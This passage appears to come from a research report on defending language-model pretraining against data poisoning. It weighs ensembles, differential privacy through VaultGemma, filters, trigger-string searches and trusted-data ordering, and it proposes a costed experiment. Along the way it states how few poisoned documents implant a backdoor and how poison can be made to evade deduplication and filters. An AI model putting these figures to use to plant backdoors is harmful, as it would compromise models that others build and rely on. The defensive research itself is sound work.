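The guarantee from partitioned voting would require an impractical number of models. Even a unanimous vote of $k$ models protects against at most $k/2$ added documents, so protecting against 250 takes at least 500 models. If 500 models split 260 billion tokens equally, each would get 520 million, enough for a model with 26 million parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Generating each token of an answer would then require a vote of 500 very weak models.

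A small ensemble might still help, even without a guarantee. Three models trained on separate thirds of the data would each see about 83 of the 250 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to implant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. Each model would have about 4.3 billion parameters, so running all three would take about as much compute as running one 13-billion-parameter model, but their answers would be worse. An attacker could respond by planting three times as many documents. Nobody appears to have tried such an ensemble in pretraining.

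### Private pretraining and VaultGemma

DP-SGD works in a single pass because it clips gradients and adds noise at every update. Google used it for all of the pretraining of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model. In its announcement, *VaultGemma*, Google Research described the model as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$.

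The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a document, an author or a website. The training code joined short documents and split long ones to fill these sequences. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate examples.

Private training needs very large batches so that the noise averages out. The run made 100,000 updates of about 518,000 sequences each on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over the 13-trillion-token dataset. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about $3.2\times10^{23}$ operations, roughly 16 times as many as one of Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter runs, though the model was a thirteenth of the size.

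The report compares the result with two models trained without privacy:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Private training may not fully explain why it trails Gemma 3, because VaultGemma was trained with the older Gemma 2 recipe.

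VaultGemma seems to have no larger successor. Sinha (2026), *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, is a June 2026 talk by one of its main contributors about privately fine-tuning existing models. Private fine-tuning would not limit the influence of poison in those models' pretraining data. Google Research's list of posts on *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* runs to October 2026, and its recent entries cover subjects such as federated learning and machine unlearning.

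### What the guarantee allows 250 documents to do

The limit that differential privacy sets grows exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. At $\varepsilon = 2$, each poisoned sequence multiplies the limit by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If each of the 250 documents fitted into one sequence, the limit would be

$$e^{250\times 2} = e^{500} \approx 10^{217}$$

times the probability of getting the backdoor from clean data. No probability can exceed 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

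Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so each would appear in two or three sequences, and all 250 would appear in about 660. One document could be enough to remove almost all of the guarantee's protection. If clean training had a 1% chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, the guarantee would limit that chance to 7.4% after one poisoned sequence, 55% after two and 99.8% after three. Even if clean training could never produce the behaviour, the small allowance $\delta$ grows with the number of poisoned sequences, and the limit reaches 100% at 13 sequences, or about five documents.

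For 660 sequences to multiply the probability by at most ten, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0035, nearly 600 times smaller than VaultGemma's. That would require far more noise than any useful language model has been trained with.

The noise might still stop a backdoor in practice. VaultGemma reproduced none of the roughly one million training passages its developers tested it on, while every earlier Gemma model reproduced some. However, this result may not extend to backdoors, because a backdoor depends on a pattern shared by hundreds of documents, rather than on one document or a few copies as a memorised passage does.

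By a rough calculation, 660 poisoned sequences contribute about 2,700 gradients over four passes, each no longer than the clipping norm $C$. If these gradients all pointed the same way, their sum could be as long as $2{,}700C$, while the noise in that direction, summed over 100,000 updates, would typically be about $194C$. Real poisoned gradients line up only partly, so the outcome is hard to predict, and the VaultGemma report describes no test with a planted backdoor.

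### Cleaning and ordering the data

A defender doesn't have to remove every poisoned document. If a filter removes a share $r$ of the poison, the attacker has to plant $1/(1-r)$ times as much. A filter that catches 90% would raise the number of poisoned documents the attacker needs from 250 to 2,500, so even a mediocre filter could be enough against an attacker who controls a few hundred pages. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall, and they are right about an attacker who can publish without limit.

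**Scoring with small models.** Developers already use small classifiers to select good text, but these are not designed to detect poison. In the computational propaganda tests, 5.5% of pages with a planted comment passed a standard set of filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters therefore made the attack harder mainly by discarding most pages of either kind. An attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the training data.

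Detectors built to find unusual examples have not done well either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried to find them with three anomaly detectors and a language model judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The dataset was for fine-tuning, and the poisoned examples were written to resemble good training data.

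A defender could instead train a small proxy model on the whole corpus and look for signs of a backdoor. Training a 600-million-parameter proxy on 260 billion tokens would take about 5% of the compute needed to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The proxy would probably learn the same simple backdoors, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant them at both sizes. Training the proxy on a random 5% of the corpus would not work, because the sample would include only about 12 of those documents.

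The defender could also examine the proxy's gradients, as GradSentry does for fine-tuning data. At GradSentry's speed of 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, 260 million documents would take between 60 and 150 days on one processor, or a few hours on a thousand. But its score was designed for short responses to questions, and nobody has tested it on pretraining text. *TraceGuard* also scores data before the main training run, using pretrained encoders, but only for multimodal data. It notes that attackers can design poison to resemble clean examples, so a filter that works at first may later fail.

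Deduplication removes copies, which stops an attacker who posts the same text everywhere. It did not affect how many planted comments survived in the computational propaganda tests. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poison in up to 50 styles on 10,000 topics, so there were few copies to remove. Neither study measured deduplication's effect on a backdoor by training models with and without it.

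A defender can search the whole corpus for rare strings shared by many otherwise unrelated documents. Souly and colleagues' trigger word, for example, appears in 250 such documents and almost nowhere else. Product codes, usernames and website footers would match too, so a second test would help, such as checking whether the text after the string is unusually hard to predict, or nearly the same every time. No one appears to have tested this on a full pretraining corpus.

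The method would easily find the unusual punctuation that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger, but it would probably miss the file paths, which were a much stronger trigger. Hu and colleagues also cite an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues in which the trigger never appears in the corpus.

**Repeating selected data.** Developers often train on their best sources several times. A defender can then measure the loss on each repeated document again, and an unusually large fall could identify poison that always ends in the same command. This would not identify poison containing random gibberish, because the loss on gibberish stays high. Repetition also helps an attacker who poisons one of the repeated sources. If the training run uses a source seven times, 36 poisoned documents provide about 250 exposures, although nobody has shown that repeated copies work as well as different documents.

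**Putting trusted data last.** In the closest test of this idea, Souly and colleagues trained a backdoored Pythia model on clean data. This weakened the backdoor without removing it, but the data was ordinary pretraining text and the training lasted for only a small part of a full run. Many developers now finish pretraining with a stage focused on high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how poison behaves in that stage. Trusted data is probably worth placing last anyway, because doing so requires no extra resources and prevents an attacker from poisoning the final part of the run.

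**Removing text that strangers can write.** The computational propaganda paper suggests stripping comments from web pages or filtering them separately. This doesn't depend on recognising the poison. It would block one route but also discard some useful discussions, and it would not stop an attacker who owns a website.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to implant a backdoor, both with each defence and with no defence. One model can provide several such measurements if each group of poisoned documents has its own trigger.

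1. **Plant two kinds of harmless backdoor.** For the first, use rare strings that make the model switch to German, with 100, 250, 1,000 and 5,000 documents for four different strings. For the second, use prose that links ordinary file paths to a harmless command, with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 documents for three different kinds of path.
2. **Train seven versions at each of three sizes**: 600 million, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. One has no poison and one has poison but no defence. The other five use a gradient filter based on a small proxy, a search for shared strings, paraphrasing, trusted data for the last tenth of training, and a combination of the two filters with trusted data last. At 13 billion parameters, train only two poisoned versions, one without a defence and one with the defence that did best at the smaller sizes.
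3. **Turn every model into an assistant that can run commands**, using the same clean data. Measure attack success after each stage, for a single attempt and for 32.
4. **Measure the side effects.** Compare each filtered model with one that lost the same number of documents at random, at least at the smallest size. Record accuracy on clean benchmarks and how often the planted behaviours appear without a trigger.
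5. **Repeat a few small runs with only one trigger each**, because several triggers in one model may affect one another.
6. **Give the best defence to a second team** that knows how it works, and let that team write new poison for another round of small runs.

A defence could reasonably be considered successful if, at every size, it raised the number of documents needed for both kinds of backdoor at least tenfold and reduced accuracy no more than random removal does.

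The computational propaganda paper provides a basis for estimating the cost. Its 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens in nine hours on four H100 nodes, which is about 290 processor-hours if each node holds eight processors. At the same efficiency, the main runs would take:

| Parameters | Tokens | Processor-hours per run | Runs | Total processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
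| 600 million | 12 billion | 31 | 21 (three seeds) | 650 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 340 | 21 (three seeds) | 7,100 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 4,200 | 7 | 29,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 14,400 | 2 (no defence and the best one) | 29,000 |

The main runs take about 66,000 processor-hours in total. Scoring, paraphrasing, post-training and the extra small runs might add a quarter, which would bring the cost to about $250,000 at $3 per processor-hour. The plan leaves out private training because a single run like VaultGemma's would take about 226,000 processor-hours, more than three times as many as all the main runs.
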